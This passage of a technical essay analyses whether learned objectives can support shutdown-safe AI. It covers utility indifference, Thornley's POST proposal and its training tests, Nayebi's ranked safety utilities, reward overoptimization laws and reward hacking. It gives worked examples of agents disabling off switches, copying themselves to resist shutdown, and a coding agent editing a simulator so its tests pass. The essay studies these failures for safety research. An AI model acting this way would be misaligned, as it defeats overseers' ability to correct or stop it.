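Yao's claim that training paths miss the safe set also needs a stronger condition than the set having zero volume. Yao's theorem about paths requires the set to have at least two fewer dimensions than the whole space. In three dimensions, for example, a path usually misses a given line but can easily cross a given surface. The weights with a shutdown gap of exactly 0 typically form a surface that separates positive gaps from negative ones. Training would have to cross that surface if it moved the weights continuously from one side to the other, but actual gradient steps jump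 over it.

When training converges, it reaches the best fit to the data exactly only in the limit. That fit still contains estimation error, so training longer would bring the learned gap closer to a slightly wrong value.

### Exact behavior can have positive probability

A stronger objection is that the target may be correct choices rather than exact scores. If a system chooses the option with the higher score, the scores can vary without changing its choice, as long as their order stays the same. The weights that produce exactly right behavior on a finite list of inputs can therefore fill a region with positive volume.

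Take a single unit that receives two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" if

w₁a + w₂b + c ≥ 0

The weights w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and c = 0.5 compute "a is greater than or equal to b" correctly for all four possible inputs, and they still do if each weight changes by up to 0.16. If the three weights are drawn from a normal distribution centered on 0, the unit computes this rule exactly in about 3.5% of draws, before any training.

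In ReLU networks, an exact value can also hold across a region of possible weights with positive volume. A ReLU unit outputs exactly 0 whenever its input is negative, which is why the proof by Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar has to treat regions of exact zeros separately. If the shutdown gap were the output of one such unit, with weights drawn symmetrically around zero and no added constant, it would be exactly 0 for half of all random starts. In those cases the slope would also be 0, so the unit would not learn and the gap would stay at 0 even if every judge preferred "shut down."

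Random weights also make some rules more likely than others. Yao treats all 16 possible yes-or-no rules for two binary inputs as equally likely, so if only one is safe, its share is 1 in 16. Yao's example of a safe rule is one that always gives the same output. The random unit above outputs "no" for every input about 28% of the time. About 1.5% of the time, it outputs "yes" only when both inputs are 1, and it never computes the rule "exactly one input is 1."

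Researchers have found a similar bias toward simple functions in larger networks. Thornley cites this work to argue that simpler conditions are easier to instill in an agent than complex ones that depend on human preferences. The bias can give a simple exact rule a substantial probability, but it helps only if the right rule is simpler than the alternatives. "Greater than or equal" and "strictly greater" are equally simple, so the bias favors neither.

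### Where the argument holds

The measure-zero argument supports a narrower claim, that two learned scores will almost surely not be exactly equal if a smooth network starts from random weights and is trained with finitely many ordinary gradient steps. The claim doesn't cover rules about which score is higher, because those can still hold after small changes in the weights. It doesn't cover L1 penalties either, because a proximal step, unlike an ordinary gradient step, can map a whole interval of values to a single point.

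It also applies strictly only to numbers with unlimited precision. Nikolaou and colleagues note that quantization, which rounds a network's numbers to a coarser grid, can produce exact matches. Suppose two scores lie between 1 and 2, and their difference before rounding is random with a standard deviation of 0.002, the typical error with a million evenly split judges. If the scores are stored as 32-bit numbers, they are identical in about one in 40,000 cases. If they are stored in bf16, where neighboring values in this range are about 0.008 apart, they are identical about 80% of the time. Rounding to bf16 would usually also erase a real preference of 0.002.

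The argument does not establish how large the remaining error is. A gap of 10⁻⁹ and a gap of 3 both count as misses, although only the second would noticeably change the model's predictions.

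## Safety designs that need an exact value, and designs that tolerate error

Whether a shutdown gap of 10⁻⁹ does any harm depends on the safety design. Some proposals for controlling AI systems work only if two quantities are exactly equal. Others only need a quantity to stay within some range, so they still work if the error is small enough. The proposals below all aim for some part of corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or shut it down.

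### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI wired to explosives, with a person's finger on the detonator. An AI that meant to misbehave would first take control of the detonator. But if it didn't care whether it blew up, it would probably leave the detonator alone, because the simpler plan has fewer ways to fail.

Designers could create this indifference by giving destruction the same utility as successful misbehavior. But they would need to know that utility exactly, and if they did, they could simply lower it. Armstrong instead calculates a correction from the agent's own utilities, whatever those are. Let U₁ be the agent's expected utility if shutdown happens and U₀ its expected utility if it doesn't, given the same history up to that point. Worlds without shutdown keep their utility u. In worlds with shutdown, the agent's utility becomes

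v = u − U₁ + U₀

The average of u over the shutdown worlds is U₁, so the average of v over those worlds is U₀. Both outcomes have the same expected utility, so the agent gains nothing by changing the probability of shutdown. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues examined a version of this idea for an agent with a shutdown button.

### What an error in the compensating term does

Suppose the compensating term is too large by e, which may be negative. Let V be the expected utility of continuing and p the probability of shutdown. Then

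expected utility = (1 − p)V + p(V + e) = V + e·p

If the agent's action affects only p, the first term is constant, and the sign of e decides whether the agent seeks or resists shutdown. Changing the probability of shutdown by Δp is worth e·Δp to the agent. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the agent never gives up more than |e| in value to change it.

An error of e = −0.02 is typical for a gap learned from 10,000 evenly split judges. If an agent with this error faces a 90% chance of shutdown and can cut it to 10% by disabling the switch, doing so is worth 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 to it. The agent disables the switch if it must give up 0.01 of value to do so, but leaves it alone if it must give up 0.02. With e = +0.02, it would instead give up as much as 0.002 to make shutdown certain. In the same situation, an agent with no compensating term that valued continuing at 10 more than shutdown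 would give up as much as 8 to disable the switch.

The error may also vary between situations. If designers train in a fixed compensation of 10, the error is zero where continuing is worth 10 more than shutdown, but −40 where continuing is worth 50 more.

Armstrong's term avoids this problem because the agent recalculates it from its own estimates, so errors in those estimates cancel. If the agent values continuing at 12 when the correct figure is 10, the compensation also rises to 12. The errors cancel only if the agent uses the same estimates for the term and for its decisions. A separately trained network that predicts the term would add its own error, and so would a term based on estimates the agent has since revised. Armstrong proves that refining the estimates is safe if the agent updates the term too. An agent that learns to distinguish two situations it had treated as one can correct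 each separately, and the earlier correction for the pair remains valid.

The calculated term can fail in other ways. If the agent becomes certain of shutdown, the formula uses the average utility of worlds with probability zero, which means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong suggests tying shutdown to a quantum measurement so that neither result is ever certain. An agent that rewrites its own code might also drop the correction, or keep it and raise the value of misbehaving in worlds that the correction doesn't cover.

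### The knife edge, and when near-indifference is enough

Thornley's remark about a knife edge refers to two theorems, one by Soares and colleagues and one by Thornley. Both assume complete preferences, so any slight improvement to one of two equally valued outcomes breaks the tie. Real options differ in many small ways, so two of them would rarely have exactly equal value.

Under the error formula, near-indifference can work as well as exact indifference, because an agent may not act on a small preference when acting carries a penalty. If every way of disabling the switch carries a penalty of at least 0.05, an agent with e = −0.02 never disables it.

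Which reading applies depends on the least an agent must give up to resist shutdown, and sometimes that is nothing. A robot might have two equally good places to park, one of which blocks the path to its off switch. Any negative e, even −10⁻⁹, then decides where it parks. Designers could add a penalty of 0.05 for interfering with the switch, but they would need to define interference. Thornley argues that this definition depends on complex human preferences, since an agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, while one that avoids it by satisfying the user is not.

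The error can also grow with the stakes. If a learned term is off by 0.2% of the value of continuing, the error e is 0.02 when continuing is worth 10, but 20 when continuing is worth 10,000. A penalty of 0.05 deters resistance only in the first case.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley's alternative gives up complete preferences. The agent has preferences only between trajectories with the same number of steps, where a trajectory is roughly everything that happens in the agent's life until shutdown. Thornley calls this condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). For example, an agent might prefer 100-step trajectories that earn its user more money to those that earn less, but have no preference between any of them and any 200-step trajectory, however profitable.

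No set of scores can describe such an agent. Thornley compares it to someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always picks mint with chips over plain mint. Pistachio would have to score the same as both kinds of mint, but mint with chips would have to score higher than plain mint.

Thornley defines preferences by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Let q be the probability that the agent chooses the longer of two trajectories. POST requires only that q lie strictly between 0 and 1. Every value in this open range has some room on both sides, so a small enough error can't move q out of it. If the training target is 0.5 and q ends up at 0.43, the agent still satisfies the condition. Under Bradley-Terry, a q of 0.43 would mean a gap of −0.28,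 while a design based on exact indifference needs a gap of 0.

A softmax gives every option a positive probability, so if the definition is taken literally, a softmax agent that chose the longer trajectory 99.9999% of the time would still "lack a preference" between lengths. It would also lack preferences between trajectories of the same length, which POST requires it to have. A practical version of the definition needs a threshold. If a probability above 99% counts as a preference, q must stay between 0.01 and 0.99, which still leaves plenty of room for error.

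Choosing at random in a single case doesn't establish POST either, because a Bradley-Terry agent with two equal scores also chooses at random. If one of those scores rises by 10, the Bradley-Terry agent chooses that option 99.995% of the time, whereas a POST agent must keep choosing at random after any improvement. Training therefore has to keep q in the range for every pair of trajectories with different lengths.

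### From random choice to accepting shutdown

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between long and short trajectories wouldn't also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Outside a simple test environment, a competent agent is never certain when it will shut down, so resisting and allowing shutdown both leave some chance of every trajectory length. The agent can then compare the two options at each length.

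Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a longer run more likely.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the short run | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips in the short run | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of the long run | 10% | 90% |
| Paperclips in the long run | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown, even though allowing it produces one more paperclip when the options are compared at each trajectory length separately. Thornley proves that an agent with no preferences between trajectory lengths chooses to allow shutdown, provided that it won't sacrifice anything to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them. Similarly, someone who likes all the flavors on a prize wheel equally won't pay the vendor to rig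 it. Thornley calls the resulting property Neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to change the probabilities of different trajectory lengths.

The argument for the premise is that training discourages waste. A coffee-fetching agent that bribed the barista to give it one of two identical cups rather than the other would waste its user's money, and training would correct this. That is a reason to expect the premise to hold in competent agents, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

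The proof doesn't depend on the exact value of q. A neutral agent also accepts shutdown when it would lose only a billionth of a paperclip by resisting, whereas a nearly indifferent agent accepts it only when the loss exceeds e·Δp. But Thornley's guarantee covers only cases where resisting is worse for at least one length and better for none. Neutrality doesn't stop the agent from resisting by copying itself to a larger server, where it makes more paperclips however long it runs.

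Training could also produce Neutrality imperfectly. If the agent places a small value e on running longer, the earlier calculation applies, and the agent resists whenever it would give up little enough by resisting.

### Indifferent agents make bad bets

Even perfect indifference has a drawback. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* proves that an agent can't always satisfy two reasonable conditions without having circular preferences. One is that it never gives anything up to influence some event, such as shutdown. The other is that it takes the option with the higher expected utility when its choice doesn't affect the event.

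In the proof's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should be indifferent to who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier urges that country's king to surrender, which reduces the country's chance of winning to 10%. Carrying a bet against the country costs an extra 0.1.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Expected payoff |
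|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Once the destination is fixed, a sensible bettor bets against the country the courier visits. But an agent that won't pay to influence the war prefers to send a bet on Northland to Northland and a bet on Southland to Southland, because each choice saves 0.1 whoever wins. These four preferences, two about which bet to place and two about where to send it, form a cycle.

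Neutrality has the same form as the condition against giving anything up to influence the event, so Thornley's agents must sometimes bet badly too. Thornley proposes a stronger condition, under which the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring the actual probabilities of different trajectory lengths. An agent that treated the war this way would give each side's victory a fixed weight, and whatever the weights, its top choice would be one of the bets with an expected payoff of 0.1.

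The agent that Soares and colleagues describe will bet at arbitrarily bad odds that it won't be shut down. It would take a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even if the press is almost certain. The compensating term makes up for whatever the agent loses when it shuts down, including lost bets. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, object that utility indifference makes an agent act as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely. These problems come from the design, so they remain even when the compensating term has no error.

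### Tests on small agents and language models

Thornley and colleagues tested a way to train POST in small grids where an agent collects coins. In one grid, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to eight. The agent plays a series of runs, and in run number i a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is 0.9, N is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the current length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the highest coin value available at that length. Dividing by m gives perfect short and long runs the same initial reward, even if the long run offers more valuable coins. The power of λ then lowers the reward for repeating a length. If the agent chose the long run ten times in a row, another perfect long run would earn 0.59 and a perfect short one 1.69.

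The agent can't see or remember its earlier runs, so it can't deliberately alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible at whichever it chooses.

The neutrality score is the entropy, in bits, of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, a 50–50 split scores 1 and always choosing the same length scores 0. A 60–40 split scores 0.97, 70–30 scores 0.88 and 90–10 scores 0.47. All of the random splits satisfy POST, so an agent can score well below 1 without violating it.

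The researchers trained agents in nine grids, with 131,072 runs per agent, and found that the method made the agents both useful and neutral. A useful agent collects a large share of the coins available at the chosen length. Learning to collect coins took few more runs than with ordinary training.

These agents stored a separate policy for every situation, so the experiment could not show whether neutrality carries over to new situations. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks in gridworlds and fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes the gridworld agents as nearly optimal in both usefulness and neutrality. On test grids, they were 11% or 18% more useful than agents with ordinary rewards, depending on the training algorithm. A fine-tuned language model achieved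 maximum usefulness and near-maximum neutrality in unfamiliar contexts.

In tests further from the training data, the method roughly halved the probability that a model would influence its own shutdown, and nearly eliminated the cases where a model was most likely to do so. But Neutrality implies that an agent never gives anything up to influence shutdown, and half the original probability is still well above zero. The argument that an agent that chooses randomly will accept shutdown also assumes that the agent is competent and has consistent preferences, which may not be true of these small language models.

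### Ranked utilities with gaps between them

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate utilities rather than trying to make it indifferent. In order of priority, they are waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. In each round, the agent can wait for approval, act immediately and disable the switch, or shut itself down.

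Under a strict ranking, the second utility would affect the choice only when two options tied exactly on the first. As the measure-zero argument suggests, learned scores would almost never tie, so the lower utilities would almost never matter. Nayebi instead adds the five utilities together with weights α₁ to α₅, each smaller than the one before. All the utilities have limited ranges, so with large enough gaps between the weights, the task reward can't outweigh the safety utilities.

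The proofs compare each kind of violation with a safe alternative. Waiting instead of acting without approval raises the first utility from −1 to 1, for a gain of 2α₁. In the worst case, the agent also replaces a truthful message with a lie, incurs the full penalty for irreversible effects, and gets the worst task result instead of the best. What remains of the gain is a margin:

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

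Here B is the largest possible size of the task utility. Similar comparisons give the margins for lying and for avoidable irreversible effects:

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₃ = |c_min|·α₄ − 2Bα₅

where c_min is the smallest nonzero penalty for an irreversible effect. If all three margins are positive, an agent that maximizes the correct total never commits any of these violations in a single round. For an agent with errors, Nayebi proves that

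P(failure) ≤ C·ε, where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃

The error ε is the planning error plus four times the model error. Planning error is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one, and model error is the largest difference between the learned and correct totals.

Take weights of 2, 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, with B = 1 and c_min = −0.5.

| Violation | Margin | Contribution to C |
|---|---|---|
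| Acting without approval, or shutting itself down | 2.88 | 0.35 |
| Lying | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| Avoidable irreversible effects | 0.03 | 33.33 |

C is about 35, and the smallest margin accounts for 96% of it. Limiting the probability of failure to 1% requires ε to be at most 0.00029. With perfect planning, this allows a model error of 0.00007 in a total that can range from −3.61 to 2.51.

Better weights make the design more tolerant of error. Raising α₄ from 0.1 to 0.4 reduces C to about 7.7. Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't help, because it divides C by ten but also makes the errors in the total ten times larger.

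The margin for irreversible effects disappears if penalties can be arbitrarily small, because a tiny penalty can't outweigh the task reward. Nayebi suggests rounding penalties up to fixed steps, or ignoring effects below some threshold. Rounding helps because it puts a minimum distance between the values, which is also why a finite list of candidates helps a learner.

### Slightly wrong utilities can produce exactly right choices

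Nayebi's formula overstates the risk from model error. Suppose the learned total is never off by more than δ, and the planner finds the best policy for that total. Replacing a violation with its safe alternative improves the correct total by at least the margin, so it improves the learned total by at least the margin minus 2δ. If δ is less than half the smallest margin, every such replacement improves the learned total, so the best policy contains no violations.

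With the example weights, any model error below 0.015 is therefore harmless in a single round. At δ = 0.01, the probability of failure is exactly zero, although the formula's upper bound is at least 35 × 0.04 = 1.4, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Every learned utility can be slightly wrong and the agent's choices will still be exactly safe. By contrast, an error of 0.01 in a compensating term would give the agent a reason to seek or resist shutdown.

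If planning errors leave the policy short of the best learned total by some amount, the probability of each violation is at most that amount divided by (margin − 2δ). With a shortfall of 0.001 and δ = 0.005, the probability of an irreversible effect is at most 5%.

### What Nayebi's bounds assume

Nayebi's abstract describes utilities learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average. The theorems require much more, because they limit the error on every possible history. If one history in a million is off by 10 and the rest are perfect, the mean-squared error is only 0.0001, but the largest error is 10, more than three times the largest margin in the example. Developers can estimate an average from random tests, but those tests may never include the history with the large error.

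Nayebi's theorem for many rounds has a further condition. The agent maximizes a discounted sum in which each round counts γ times as much as the one before. A safe choice now could lower the agent's utility in every later round, so the margins must outweigh an upper limit on that loss:

each margin > 2·B_max·γ/(1 − γ)

where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ is an upper limit on the size of one round's total, whether positive or negative.

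This condition appears to require γ to be below 1/9. The third margin is less than α₄ because |c_min| is at most 1, and B_max is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are all larger than α₄. The condition therefore requires α₄ > 8α₄·γ/(1 − γ), which holds only if γ is less than 1/9. Including the other two margins lowers the limit to 1/11, and with the example weights it is about 0.004. Thornley and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 in their gridworlds. An agent with γ below 1/9 hardly plans ahead, since it discounts a reward two rounds away to less than 1/81 of its value.

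In the July 2025 version of the proofs, Nayebi puts the limit as high as 1/3, reasoning that designers can raise α₄ to enlarge the third margin. But α₄ must stay below the first three weights, so raising it far enough means raising them too, which increases B_max. For higher γ, Nayebi proposes clipping rewards to a narrower range. If the clipping applies equally to every round, it also limits the margins, and the condition still fails for any γ of 1/2 or more.

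The theorem gives only sufficient conditions, so an agent that doesn't meet this one could still be safe. The safety utilities mostly concern the current round, so designers could have the agent satisfy them one round at a time and plan ahead only for its task. That agent would not need the condition, but the theorem would not cover it, because the theorem's agent maximizes the discounted sum of all five utilities.

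Even when γ is small enough, the bound weakens quickly over time because it includes the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. For γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, the factor is about 1.1 billion. Late rounds contribute so little to the discounted sum that a nearly optimal plan can include serious violations near the end.

The guarantee is also limited to one agent and the copies that inherit its utilities, not groups of separately designed agents. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that are each corrigible alone can become incorrigible as a group when they respond strategically to one another.

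## How much a small error matters once the objective is optimized hard

A penalty of 0.05 for interfering with the off switch outweighs a typical error of 0.02 in the learned shutdown gap. But a capable agent may compare many ways of interfering, each with its own error. Suppose it considers 10,000 plans whose errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02, and leaving the switch alone scores exactly 0. The error exceeds the penalty for about 62 of the plans, and the best of them scores about 0.027, so the agent chooses it over leaving the switch alone.

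Optimization selects options with high scores, and an option can score high because it is good or because the score is wrong. Overoptimization means optimizing a learned score so hard that the quantity it was meant to measure stops improving or gets worse.

### Why average error understates the harm

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to optimize against a reward model. A language model writes n answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the true scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is exactly right about all but one in 10,000 answers. Those rare answers have a true score of −3 but a learned score of 7, higher than any other answer's.

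| Answers sampled | Chance of picking a bad answer | Average error of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 6.3 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 10 |

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the reward model, but it can make an answer more likely, by a factor of at most n. The average size of the reward model's error can therefore grow by at most the same factor. To guarantee an average error below 0.1 with 10,000 samples, designers would need a reward model with an average error below 0.00001 before selection.

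Other errors do much less damage. If each learned score is the true score plus independent normal noise, with half the standard deviation of the true scores, the expected true score is always 80% of the learned one. The best of 10,000 answers then has a learned score of about 4.3 and a true score of about 3.4. The learned score is too high, but choosing from more answers still improves the expected true score.

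Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It cannot explain a fall in true quality, which they attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart, where optimization moves the answers outside the range of the training data and a pattern the reward model relies on no longer holds. For example, longer answers may always be better within the training data but stop being better past some length it doesn't cover.

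### The rise and fall of true reward

Measuring this effect with human judges would take a very large number of labels. Gao and colleagues instead let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the role of the judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, and optimized language models from the GPT-3 series against them. They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the optimized model from the original one. With d as the square root of that divergence, the true reward followed

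best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants. In both cases the true reward first rises and then falls. Under the best-of-n formula it peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

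Larger reward models had a smaller β, so true reward began to fall later. Penalizing divergence had only the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same average loss hold up equally well under optimization. Average error can therefore help compare similar reward models, though it doesn't measure the harm from optimizing them.

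Overoptimization can happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's judgments in place of true reward.

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher true reward and less overoptimization, but they could not find a simple formula for the effect.

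### A law for data and divergence

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose such a formula. In their model, every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of the responses suitable. The designers have M comparisons, and chose the pairs without knowing the rewards or which prompts would come up. The optimized policy may diverge from a base policy, which knows nothing about the rewards, by at most K nats on average. The policy's expected gain in true reward over the base policy is then at most

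σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The first uses only the divergence. Under the base policy, the reward of the chosen response is a draw from the normal distribution, so a general inequality shows that a divergence of K can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Choosing t to minimize this bound gives σ√(2K).

The other bound uses only the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best suitable response among those. About 2pM of them suit a given prompt. The expected maximum of m normal draws grows no faster than σ√(2 log m), and setting m = 2pM leads to the second term. This bound doesn't depend on how the reward model is fitted, and label noise cannot raise it.

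Aouad and colleagues also show that designers can come close to the limit. Their method takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair once, which ranks all the responses when the labels are noiseless. For large budgets, choosing the best suitable response from this ranking achieves the value given by the same formula with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). Since log √M is half of log M, this value and the limit differ by a factor of at most about √2.

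The table leaves out p and smaller terms. The last column gives the number of samples, N, at which the divergence of best-of-N, about log N − 1, reaches the budget.

| Comparisons | Largest gain, in standard deviations | Useful divergence (nats) | Samples in best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 2,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 13.8 | 2.7 million |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 7.4 | 27.6 | 2.7 trillion |

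Each row has the square of the previous row's number of comparisons, which doubles the logarithm and multiplies the attainable gain by √2, or about 1.4. Going from one million comparisons to two million adds only about 2.5%. The divergence budget should grow with log M, so ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 more nats of optimization. Designers who set a smaller budget miss some of the gain that the data supports, while those who set a larger one risk overoptimization.

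The limit levels off once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), so the theorem doesn't imply that true reward falls. The proof includes a reward model that nobody can overoptimize. It scores each response by its expected true reward given the data, so a response the data gives no information about gets an average score. Any policy's expected learned reward then equals its expected true reward, and maximizing one maximizes the other, although nearly every individual score is wrong. This equality depends on knowing the distribution of true rewards and on prompts being independent of the data. Ordinary reward models have no such guarantee for unfamiliar responses.

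### Tests with up to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by the large model. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses, tried best-of-N for many values of N, and recorded the highest true reward. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the same responses to approximate the best policy under a divergence penalty.

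They then fitted a + b·f(M) to the peak rewards from ten training runs. For the smallest model with best-of-N and noiseless labels, f(M) = √(log M) explained 0.992 of the variance, log M explained 0.990, √M 0.803 and M 0.571. The larger models gave similar results, with 0.989 and 0.972 for √(log M).

In the noisy runs, the judge chose between answers with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which flipped 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The square-root-logarithmic formula still explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variance for the two smaller models. For best-of-N with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, though, log M fitted slightly better, explaining 95.4% of the variance against the formula's 95.1%.

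These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range once a and b are fitted. Statistical tests favored √(log M) for the two larger models with noiseless labels, but could not distinguish the two formulas for the smallest. The difference matters for extrapolation, because squaring the amount of data would double the growing part of the gain under log M but multiply it by only about 1.4 under √(log M).

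The true rewards in the experiment were not normally distributed, so the formula seems to hold even when its assumptions are somewhat violated. But the judge was a model rather than a group of people, and the researchers selected among existing responses instead of training a new policy.

### Rewards that are safe over every policy

Designers would not need to limit optimization if raising the learned reward could never lower the true one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A constant reward is trivially unhackable with any other because it ranks all policies equally. They prove that when all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if both order the policies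 identically, ties included.

A policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state, so its graph is like a tilted plane. If the planes for two rewards tilt in even slightly different directions, some step goes uphill on one and downhill on the other. A policy that can choose actions at random can take small steps in any direction. When the slopes point one degree apart, the rewards disagree about whether a step is an improvement for one in 180 random steps. The disagreement disappears only when the angle is exactly zero, and a learned reward will almost never meet that condition.

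Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because those also allow small steps in every direction. But Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some non-trivial reward that orders the policies differently.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to its owner. The learned reward is 1 for each room. If the robot must choose a definite set of rooms, it has only eight policies, and the two rewards never rank any two policies in opposite orders. This holds for any kitchen value from 0.5 to 2.5, so the learned reward has some margin for error. If the kitchen is worth 3, the owner prefers cleaning the kitchen alone to cleaning the attic and bedroom, but the learned reward favors the attic and bedroom.

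The margin disappears if the robot can choose at random. With the original values, cleaning only the kitchen has a true reward of 2 and a learned reward of 1. Cleaning the attic every time and the bedroom one time in ten has an average true reward of 1.15 and an average learned reward of 1.1.

Skalse and colleagues' definition counts even the smallest reversal, and they call it "arguably too strict". They also note that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. They suggest ignoring reversals that reduce the true value by less than some tolerance, which again leaves room for small errors in the learned reward. For example, if the learned value of every policy is off by at most δ, no reversal can reduce the true value by more than 2δ.

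*Correlated Proxies* (2024) weakens the condition further by requiring the learned and true rewards to be correlated only on the states and actions that a base policy produces. The two rewards may differ by any amount on those the policy rarely or never produces. This condition describes ordinary reward models better and shows why it is useful to keep the optimized policy close to the base policy.

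### How much information a safe objective needs

A reversal that does little harm is tolerable, so it matters how bad the result of hard optimization can get. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed learned reward. The reward is consequentialist, meaning it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

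Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold set between two baselines. The higher baseline, the "contemporary value", is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline, the "primordial value", is the best expected true reward from fully optimizing a reward function that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot doing this might rearrange the world to match an arbitrary pattern. They assume that the primordial value is not negative, and in the cases they have in mind it is near zero and far below the contemporary value.

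Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward, in bits, that the learned reward must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ (1/a) × KL(V ‖ v)

Here V is the safety threshold and v is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. KL(V ‖ v) is the divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. An outcome's attainability is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent trying to produce that outcome would succeed, and a is the highest attainability of any outcome.

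The division by a arises because the designers fix the reward before they know which outcomes will be possible. If all outcomes are sorted into a billion groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable, the agent will pick the highest-scoring outcome in that group. The learned reward must therefore rank a safe outcome highest in nearly every group. If V is 0.5 and v is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits, and a billion groups require about 4 billion bits. A judge's answer to one comparison supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 4 billion comparisons.

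Marklund and colleagues give a much larger estimate for a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Specifying one safe future might take terabytes, and the designers might need millions or billions of them. In their example, the agent gets a reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could rule out either trick once they knew about it, but there are too many tricks to list in advance.

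The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, and that they are independent of which outcomes are attainable. Learning the reward of one outcome therefore gives no information about the others, although reward models are meant to generalize from examples. A second version allows perfect generalization within categories of outcomes, and *a* then measures how attainable a category is. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little, assuming that similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable in a given environment.

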